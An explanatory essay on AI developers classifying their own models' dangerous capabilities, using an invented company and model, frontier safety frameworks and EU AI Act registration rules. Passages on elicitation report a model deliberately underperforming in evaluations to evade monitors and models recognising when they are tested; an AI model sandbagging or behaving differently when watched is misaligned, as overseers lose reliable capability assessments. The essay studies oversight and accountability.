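# Public Registration as a Check on Developers' Own Classification of Dangerous AI Capabilities

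## What is developer self-classification, and what would make it contestable?

Developer self-classification means that an AI company decides how dangerous its own model is, and therefore which precautions it must take. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. They compare the results with limits they have mostly written themselves, then act on their own conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Whether developers should hold this power is a separate question from what they would have to disclose before a regulator, a rival or a member of the public could test how they used it.

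In an invented case, a company called Larkfield has trained a model called Tern. Larkfield's published rules require it to add protections once a model can give significant help to a person with an ordinary science degree who wants to make and use a biological weapon. Larkfield runs three tests. On written questions about laboratory problems, Tern scores higher than the experts Larkfield hired for comparison. In a trial, 40 science graduates plan a harmless stand-in project, and the 20 who have Tern do a little better than the 20 who have only a search engine, though with so few people the gap could be chance. Three outside biologists then spend a week trying to get dangerous help out of the model. Two call the help modest and one calls it serious. A committee of five employees reviews the results and concludes that Tern falls just below the company's limit for biological weapons.

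Tern goes on sale the following week. Anyone with a credit card can use it, with the same general filters as last year's model. Larkfield keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy) under its ordinary security. Nobody at the company has to check what Tern can do in biology again until the next scheduled test.

If the committee had read the same results the other way, Larkfield would have had to tighten security for the model's weights, filter biological requests, check who was using the model and monitor their activity in real time. It would have had to delay the release until these measures were ready. Real companies make similar commitments in their safety frameworks, the published documents that set out a developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve such documents by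 the testing organisation METR, lists safeguards on release in all twelve, security for the weights in eleven and conditions for halting a release in nine.

### The terms

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are due. *Self-classification* is the developer's own decision about whether its model or system crosses a threshold or falls into a legal risk category. A *negative classification*, such as the one Larkfield made about Tern, is a decision that the model has not crossed the threshold or that the stricter rules do not apply.

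A model with a "negative" classification can still be dangerous. The US developer Anthropic has two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the published report on the model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed the successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

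Doubt can also lead a developer to choose the stricter classification. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. The company still treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were applying different thresholds, so their decisions do not contradict each other, but they show that test results often leave the classification to the developer's judgment.

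A developer's classification can be less closely tied to its safeguards than at Larkfield. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* notes that Anthropic introduced safeguards for both known and novel weapons, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but when a developer classifies a model as below a threshold, the threshold leaves such safeguards to the developer's discretion, and the developer may drop them if a competitor releases a model first.

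### Why a negative classification is harder to supervise

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can see effects such as new filters, identity checks or a delayed release. A regulator who knows of the decision can ask whether the promised safeguards are in place. But a decision that the model is below the threshold triggers no duties, so there is nothing to inspect, and there may be no public record of the decision unless a separate rule makes the developer publish it. Outsiders can't tell a model that its developer tested carefully and cleared from one that its developer tested badly or never tested.

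One would also expect Larkfield to correct a mistake much more often when it has classified a model too high than too low. If it wrongly puts Tern above the threshold, Larkfield itself bears the consequences, knows all the facts and has every reason to look again. The people who would suffer from Tern being wrongly put below the threshold have never heard of the committee.

When a test elicits dangerous help from a model, that is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but failing to elicit any may only mean that the test was weak. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. They also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. To judge a negative classification, an outsider therefore needs to know how thoroughly the developer tested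 the model, which the classification alone does not show.

European data protection authorities faced a legal version of this problem in January 2026. The EU's AI Act lets the provider of a system in a listed high-risk area conclude that its own system is not high-risk. The European Commission had proposed that providers no longer have to register that conclusion, though they would still have to document their reasoning and hand it over on request. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for keeping the registration requirement. Authorities learn from registration that such a system exists, which may lead them to ask for the documents. Without it, the two bodies argued, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". The same applies to Tern, because a right to request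 a file is of little use to officials who don't know the file exists.

### Five conditions for a contestable decision

A decision is contestable when outsiders can see it, test it against stated reasons and challenge it before someone with power to change it. Governments have long had to make their decisions contestable, and *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the features of Australian administrative law that make this possible. The person affected receives notice of the decision and of how to seek a review, and gets a statement of reasons on request. Several kinds of review are available, and some reviewers can replace the decision.

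The list has no entry for the rule itself, presumably because an official applies a statute that anyone can look up. A developer usually writes its own rule, so for self-classification the rule has to go on the list. That makes five conditions:

1. The decision is visible: outsiders can find out that the developer classified this model, when, and which way.
2. The developer states the rule it applied, in the wording in force on that day.
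3. The developer gives its grounds: the tests, the results, and the reasoning that led from them to the verdict.
4. Someone outside has a route to object, and somebody has to answer.
5. Someone other than the developer can overturn the decision.

Suppose a university microbiologist who uses Tern in her work comes to suspect that Larkfield got it wrong.

She cannot begin to contest a decision she cannot see. She can see that a model is on sale, but not whether a committee cleared it or no committee met, so if she writes to ask about "the biological weapons decision", she may be asking about a decision nobody made. In administrative law, notice goes to the person whose visa or benefit is at stake. Tern's classification exposes everyone to a little risk, so there is no one person to notify, and publication is the nearest substitute.

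Suppose Larkfield announces that Tern "poses no unacceptable biological risk" but does not publish its threshold. The microbiologist demonstrates that Tern got a first-year student past a laboratory problem that usually takes a month. Larkfield answers that this is not the kind of help it had in mind, and she has no published threshold to check that answer against. The threshold's wording matters because how much a model helps depends on what it is compared with. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI's threshold for novices compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's lowest threshold for biological weapons uses a baseline without generative AI. Some companies, as Bengio and colleagues note, look instead at how much a model adds to the risk from models already on the market. Larkfield gave its comparison group a search engine.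 If it had given them a rival's chatbot, Tern might have added nothing and so passed. The threshold's date matters too, because all twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for changing their frameworks over time.

Because she can see the threshold but not the grounds for the classification, she can disagree with Larkfield but cannot show where it went wrong. She does not know that the trial had 40 people, or that one of the three biologists dissented. If she did, she could object that a trial of that size will miss anything short of a large effect, so its result is poor evidence that Tern is below the threshold. Lyons and colleagues describe a Houston school district that used a private company's scoring system to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them. The company treated its methods as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they had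 no meaningful way to challenge the dismissals without that information.

Outsiders do use published grounds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses the public evidence for Anthropic's verdict and makes two points that nobody could have made about Tern. The first is that the verdict rested mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people probed it. The second is that, to the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold dated from a system card of May 2026.

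However, no one has to reply to a published critique. If Larkfield has no procedure for objections and no authority runs one, the microbiologist's case goes no further than a blog post. A bad procedure has much the same effect as none. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about the removal of online content. Of these, 245 had not appealed, some because they did not know how or expected no response, and many of the 230 who did appeal found that instructions were missing or got no reply. A procedure can also be open to the wrong people. Australian law generally requires an objector to be someone the decision affected, and Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. Both approaches suit a dispute over a refused loan better than one over Tern. Under a strict test of who is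 affected, the microbiologist is no more affected than anyone else and may have no right to object.

Finally, suppose Larkfield opens a complaints address and sends her objection to the same five employees, who uphold their decision. Internal review is usually the first step in Australia too, but an outside tribunal that reviews the merits can then look at the facts again and make a fresh decision. A court can consider only whether the decision-making was lawful and, if it was not, order the original decision-maker to decide again. The difference would be large for Tern, because a reviewer with only the court's kind of power would ask whether Larkfield ran the tests it had promised and convened its committee. It did both, so the classification would stand, however weak the trial.

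Even the power to overturn a decision can be too narrow. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons et al., 2021) describes how Australia spent four years using an automated system, since nicknamed "robo-debt", to raise debts against welfare recipients. A tribunal cancelled debts on appeal for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it until a class action forced it to concede that the system was unlawful. Many recipients never contested their notices. The paper concludes that contestation should be the last line of defence, partly because it puts the work on the person who objects. If the microbiologist gets Tern reclassified but Larkfield keeps its 40-person trial, the next model will be classified using the same inadequate test, and someone will again have to contest the result in their own time.

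### How registration differs from licensing, audit and incident reporting

Public registration means filing a standard entry in an official database that anyone can read. The EU has such a database. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that, after the dispute of early 2026, the EU kept the requirement for providers to register systems they judge not to be high-risk. There are also proposals for registers of AI models, including *AI Model Registries* (2024), which focuses mainly on what governments can see and enforce.

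Under registration, Larkfield can release Tern once it has filed the entry. It does not need the authority's permission, as it would under licensing, and the authority's silence does not count as approval.

A third-party auditor examines Larkfield's model or procedures and reaches a separate judgement, whereas a register entry holds Larkfield's own account, which may be wrong.

Incident reporting starts after an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Larkfield would register Tern's classification at release, when there is no incident to report.

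A register entry could meet the first three of the five conditions by itself if the form has fields for the verdict, the threshold and the grounds. The other two, the microbiologist's right to an answer and somebody's power to reclassify Tern, would have to come from the law that establishes the register.

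## How do developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow much the same steps. Each company writes a threshold, chooses tests as proxies for it, tries to elicit the model's full capabilities, interprets the results and has senior people approve the conclusion. None classifies a model by test scores alone, and employees use their judgement at every step.

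The developers' current frameworks date from different times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fourth revision since February. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The two OpenAI documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone who asks OpenAI whether a model has crossed a threshold has to specify which threshold they mean.

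### Writing the threshold

A developer first has to choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. When OpenAI adopted this list in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. OpenAI therefore no longer classifies how persuasive a model is under this framework.

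Each of the three areas has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

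The wording of the thresholds leaves developers a lot of room for judgment. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if the model can give novices "meaningful" help to create known threats, but it does not quantify "meaningful". Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons more precisely. The model must be able to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that there are hundreds of such specialists, assumes that the team has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Anthropic still has to judge whether a model can do all of the specialist's work or only the easier parts.

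Even numerical thresholds can be hard to apply. OpenAI will classify a model as Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the second test comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first, and nobody can apply it, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement. The first test might be met sooner but looks even harder to measure. Anthropic's equivalent threshold requires only a doubling in the pace of progress, but Anthropic must then judge whether automation plausibly caused much of it.

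Google DeepMind instead added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026, where its framework had previously used only "critical capability levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls for proportionate assessment and safeguards at the tracked levels, once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches the critical level. Deciding that a model is below the critical level therefore no longer frees the company from every duty, but the company must now judge two thresholds instead of one.

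### Choosing the tests

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. For an update, or a smaller model made from a larger one, the company first has to decide whether the new model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, settles doubtful cases. A smaller version of a model that OpenAI has already classified as below High normally needs no extra safety measures.

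A company can't test a biological weapons threshold directly, since that would mean helping novices make a weapon, so it has to use proxies. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. Its biological tests cover the process of making a weapon, from first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If the results leave doubt, the company can commission what it calls deep dives, such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, or studies in a physical laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for the High and the Critical threshold.

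Anthropic doesn't commit to particular tests for deciding whether a model has passed a threshold. It admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on these evaluations, and it bases its recommendations on written arguments for safety instead. This seems honest, given that tests in this field go out of date within months. But it also makes the classification harder to contest, because a developer can choose a convenient test as the decisive one after seeing the results, and outsiders have no earlier commitment to cite against it.

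Even a test agreed on in advance may stop being informative. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explains that it worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI was right to distrust the perfect score, and checking it strengthened the case for a stricter classification. But a developer could also dismiss an alarming score as contaminated without testing further, and outsiders would notice only if they could see both the score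 and the reason for discounting it.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model usually does worse in a quick test than when used by someone who has spent weeks learning to get the most out of it. Developers call the effort to close that gap elicitation. OpenAI tests its models at their most capable settings, using versions that almost never refuse and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task). If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it should also test what the model could do after further training, because attackers could do that training themselves.

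OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It then has to guess, without a formula, how far the model's true ability exceeds that bound. Other developers promise less, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven of the twelve policies covered elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities.

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder if the model can deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This doesn't show that Astra does so habitually, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a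 testing method that overcomes it. Otherwise, employees should also make a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried.

GPT-6.2 Astra recognised more often than GPT-6 Astra that it was being tested, which makes its scores harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that its results fell slightly on the High-level biological tests but improved a little on the Critical-level ones, and worries that the model may have been holding back. The slight fall could equally be due to chance or a real loss of ability, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

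### Interpreting the results

At OpenAI, the automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may stop there. Scores above them do not automatically mean that the model has crossed the threshold, because OpenAI bases the classification on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests were. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes holistic assessments that end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

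Developers cannot avoid some judgement, as the best experiment so far on AI help for biology novices shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was the number of people who completed the core sequence, which was four (5.2%) in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

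The trial found no significant difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. But the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and in growing cells the gap was fairly large, 69% against 55%. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced participants' chance of success or more than doubled it.

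That result does not clearly show whether the models crossed OpenAI's High threshold. A developer that wanted a negative classification could accurately cite the main outcome, and a critic could just as accurately cite the cell cultures and the upper end of the interval. The core sequence was so difficult that hardly anyone in either group finished it, which left little chance of detecting a difference. A larger trial, or one with easier tasks, would have been more informative, but this one already took a whole summer, and the models it tested were no longer the newest when the results came out in February 2026.

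### Internal review and sign-off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on a release. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse the leadership's decisions, and the board's safety committee can demand reports. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and can report suspected breaches of the framework. These checks are useful, but they are all internal to OpenAI.

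Outside evaluators can contribute evidence when OpenAI decides that a release warrants their involvement and suitable evaluators are available. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such assessment. The organisation, which works on biological risk, got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump. It also found that an early version, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Outside testing can therefore lead to a changed safeguard in under three weeks, but SecureBio had no vote on the classification.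 *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI self-improvement was the only tracked area in the GPT-5.5 system card without any external evaluator.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, with some passages removed, explaining its reasoning about what its models can do, how they might cause harm and whether its safeguards are adequate. It aims to have independent outsiders review them. These reviewers can question the company's account of how a capability would lead to harm, which a test cannot do. Developers call such an account a risk model or threat model, and the threshold depends on it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. Outside experts may inform them, but OpenAI's framework does not require anyone outside the company to validate them.

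*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified how much risk they would tolerate or named a capability level at which they would pause development. The study scored what companies had written, so a careful developer with a terse document would do badly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since.

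### When the developer cannot rule the capability out

When the evidence does not settle the matter, a developer can apply the safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. This is precautionary classification.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. In August 2025 Google DeepMind took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level for such weapons, which is set below the critical level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders later disputed whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards its framework called for.

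Precaution makes sense when evidence is as slow to gather and as ambiguous as the Hong trial's. Unnecessary precautions would subject some legitimate users to needless refusals and checks, but if the developer waited for proof, someone might use the model to build a weapon before the proof arrived.

The frameworks don't specify how much doubt is enough to treat a model as having crossed a threshold. No developer can rule out a capability completely, so "we cannot rule it out" must mean that the doubt has passed some level, and the developer sets that level case by case. Anthropic, despite its doubts, placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Another company with the same doubts might have treated the model as above the threshold without breaking any written rule. When a developer says that it is "treating" a model as High as a precaution, outsiders learn which safeguards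 to expect but much less about what the model can do.

### Decisions in 2026

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it determined whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

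By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The strongest evidence came from experts who set the model to work on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built a full attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score because the model produced working attacks. OpenAI still had to generalize from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems, which seems fair but was not tested.

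OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the more burdensome classification and announcing its doubts early. But within four weeks the company decided how dangerous Astra was, what that level of danger required and that it had done enough. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. Some training and testing of Astra was then continuing under the new controls, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

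OpenAI classifies a model as High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In mid-2026, OpenAI placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High in their system card. In November, it classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High, but not the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that Astra was High "rather than dodging". Outsiders can test a model on research tasks, but they cannot watch OpenAI's researchers at work, so OpenAI's classifications rest on facts that only it has, whether or not it rates a model High.

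Anthropic also reached different conclusions about two biological thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In another essay that month, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

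Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. For novel weapons, Anthropic now plans protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, applied to more kinds of use, along with work on the most worrying threats and advice to policymakers. Only the industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain no significant help. If Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.2 above CB-2, it would have had to take the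 measures it plans for itself, but not to meet the industry recommendation, which it has said that it cannot commit to alone.

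## What does the European Union require developers to register?

No European law requires developers to publicly register their own assessments of whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The closest rule, in the EU's AI Act of 2024, concerns how AI systems are used. A provider (the company that sells a system under its own name) that decides its system is exempt from the Act's stricter rules must list the system in a public database. The rule applies to tools for tasks such as handling job applications or marking exams, and does not cover the biological capabilities of a model like Tern. It is still a useful precedent, because European legislators spent almost eight months arguing about how much a company that exempts its own system should have to tell the public.

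### How a provider exempts its own system

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system meant for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee it, among other duties.

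Article 6(3) contains the exception. A provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
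- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Tern, uses the model to build FormFit, a tool that copies job applications into a standard layout before a recruiter reads them. Recruitment is a listed use, but Larkfield could argue that FormFit only does preparatory work. That argument would fail if the tool also ranked the applicants. The case would be harder if FormFit shortened long answers, because a summary can omit a detail that would have won the applicant an interview.

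Article 6(4) requires Larkfield to document its assessment before it sells FormFit and to hand over the document if a national authority asks. Article 49(2) also requires the company to register itself and the tool in the EU database before the sale. No official has to approve the assessment or the entry. Entries for tools used in law enforcement, migration or border control go into a part of the database that only authorities can read.

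### How an authority can reopen the decision

Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on sale, can reopen the decision. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a provider has wrongly exempted a system must evaluate the system. Like an Australian tribunal that reviews the merits, it can replace the original decision with its own. If it finds the system to be high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the rules. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply and take the system off the market. A provider that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine even if it then complies. The article specifically mentions the database as a source for authorities' checks.

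Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to an authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be affected, so the microbiologist from Larkfield's story could complain about FormFit even if she had never applied for a job through it. However, the authority only has to take her complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and gives her no right to a decision on the classification.

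In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. Because Larkfield built both Tern and FormFit, it would answer to the AI Office, which can act on a complaint, order access to a system, inspect offices and bring in outside experts. It can also fine a company for infringing any applicable provision of the Act. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, and apparently its decisions to close a case without finding a breach.

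Under the new rules, if a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a provider, the AI Office has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. It has no such duty to respond to members of the public like the microbiologist, though she could try to persuade her national authority to make the request.

### The Commission's case for deleting the register entry

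The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, would have abolished registration for exempted systems but kept the requirement to document the assessment. The Commission reasoned that registration was a "disproportionate compliance burden" because these systems pose no significant risk.

That argument relies on providers classifying their systems correctly, but the register exists so that others can find the cases in which they didn't.

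In the staff working document that accompanied the proposal, the European Commission also estimated the savings from the exemption. It started with 222,750 companies in the EU that use AI and assumed that a third of them also develop it. It took 10% of those, or 7,425, as a proxy for the companies with high-risk systems, and assumed that at most a fifth of these, or 1,485, could use the exemption. Each would save at most two and a half hours of filling in the form, at €40 an hour, for a total of at most €148,500 a year.

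The Commission expected the whole package to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, and deleting the register entry accounted for about 0.05% of that at most. The estimate for the register entry is rough because it counts companies rather than systems. It would be too low if many companies had several exempted systems, but even a tenfold error would leave the sum small. The document did not estimate the value of what authorities and the public would lose. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised the savings estimates for the wider package as simplistic and one-sided.

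The Commission could have made a better argument about cost. Filling in a form takes little time, but a company that explains itself in public may want a lawyer to check every word, and it may have to handle complaints. This could easily cost more than €100. But registration is partly meant to create some of this extra work, since a company that expects strangers to read its reasons is likely to think harder about them.

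Member States asked the European Commission whether it had considered ways to cut the burden and still keep systems traceable. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national delegations on 9 January, the Commission answered that removing the registration duty for exempt systems was proportionate and that strong safeguards would remain. It added that providers of these systems could no longer get into trouble for failing to register. The Commission promised guidelines on what a provider's documentation should cover but saw no need for a binding template, so providers would largely have chosen the form and detail of their own documentation.

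### The objections and the compromise

Sixty organisations, public bodies and individuals signed a joint letter against the deletion, according to *AI Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The letter, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, argues that authorities would not know how many companies exempt themselves, and so would not notice if, for instance, one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. Officials could use a gap like that to decide where to look, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the law.

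Access Now and the other signatories also argued that a rival that quietly exempts its product can undercut a provider of a similar product that accepts the high-risk rules and pays for testing, documentation and oversight. With a public register, the careful provider can at least see what its rival has claimed and complain. Without one, they added, people affected by a system would lack the information they need to challenge an exemption. They considered €100 per company far too little to justify these losses.

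The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data protection bodies, added that the register can also help customers. An employer considering FormFit can check why Larkfield considers it exempt and take that into account when managing its own risks. This works only if the register includes the provider's reasons.

By spring, Parliament and the Council (which represents the Member States' governments) both wanted to keep the entry but shorten it. EDRi's letter *Safeguard the AI Act* (15 April 2026) objected that both positions left out the reason for the exemption and the countries where the provider sells the system. The objection did not succeed. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. In the recitals, the European Union called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability",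 but it shortened the entry for proportionality.

### An entry before and after the amendment

*Annex VIII* of the EU AI Act sets out what a provider must enter. Section B, which covers exempted systems, originally had nine points. The amendment deletes point 7, the short summary of the provider's grounds, and point 9, the list of Member States where the system is available. (Points 7 and 9 are different in Section A, which covers high-risk systems.) Larkfield's hypothetical entry for FormFit would change as follows.

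| Point in Section B | Original entry | Entry after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Provider and any representatives | Larkfield, with contact details | The same |
| 4. Name of the system | FormFit | The same |
| 5. Intended purpose | Puts job applications into a standard layout for recruiters | The same |
| 6. Condition under Article 6(3) | Preparatory task | The same |
| 7. Short summary of the grounds | "FormFit copies text into fixed fields. It does not score, rank or shorten applications, and recruiters can open the original." | Deleted |
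| 8. Status | On the market | The same |
| 9. Member States | Germany, Ireland, Spain | Deleted |

The shorter entry still has some value. It shows that Larkfield has exempted FormFit and names the legal condition it relies on, which anyone can look up in the Act. A recruiter who notices that FormFit has started to rank applicants can compare this with the stated purpose and complain.

However, the deleted summary was the only part of the entry in which Larkfield would have had to explain why the condition applied. The example summary contains three claims that a user could check: FormFit doesn't rank applications, it doesn't shorten them, and the original stays available. The phrase "preparatory task" contains no such claims. If FormFit did shorten applications, the entry with the summary would have been false, but the new one might be true, depending on how one reads the condition. The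 recruiter could still complain, but would first have to work out Larkfield's reasoning.

Removing the summary can't have saved much money, because Larkfield must still write the full assessment and would only have had to condense it. Losing point 9 matters less in any single case, but the register can no longer support the comparison between countries that Access Now had in mind. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several European organisations, welcomes the decision to keep the entry but concludes that regulators, researchers and affected people will find it harder to check classifications. That seems right for researchers and affected people, but regulators can still request the full assessment if the short entry gives them a reason to.

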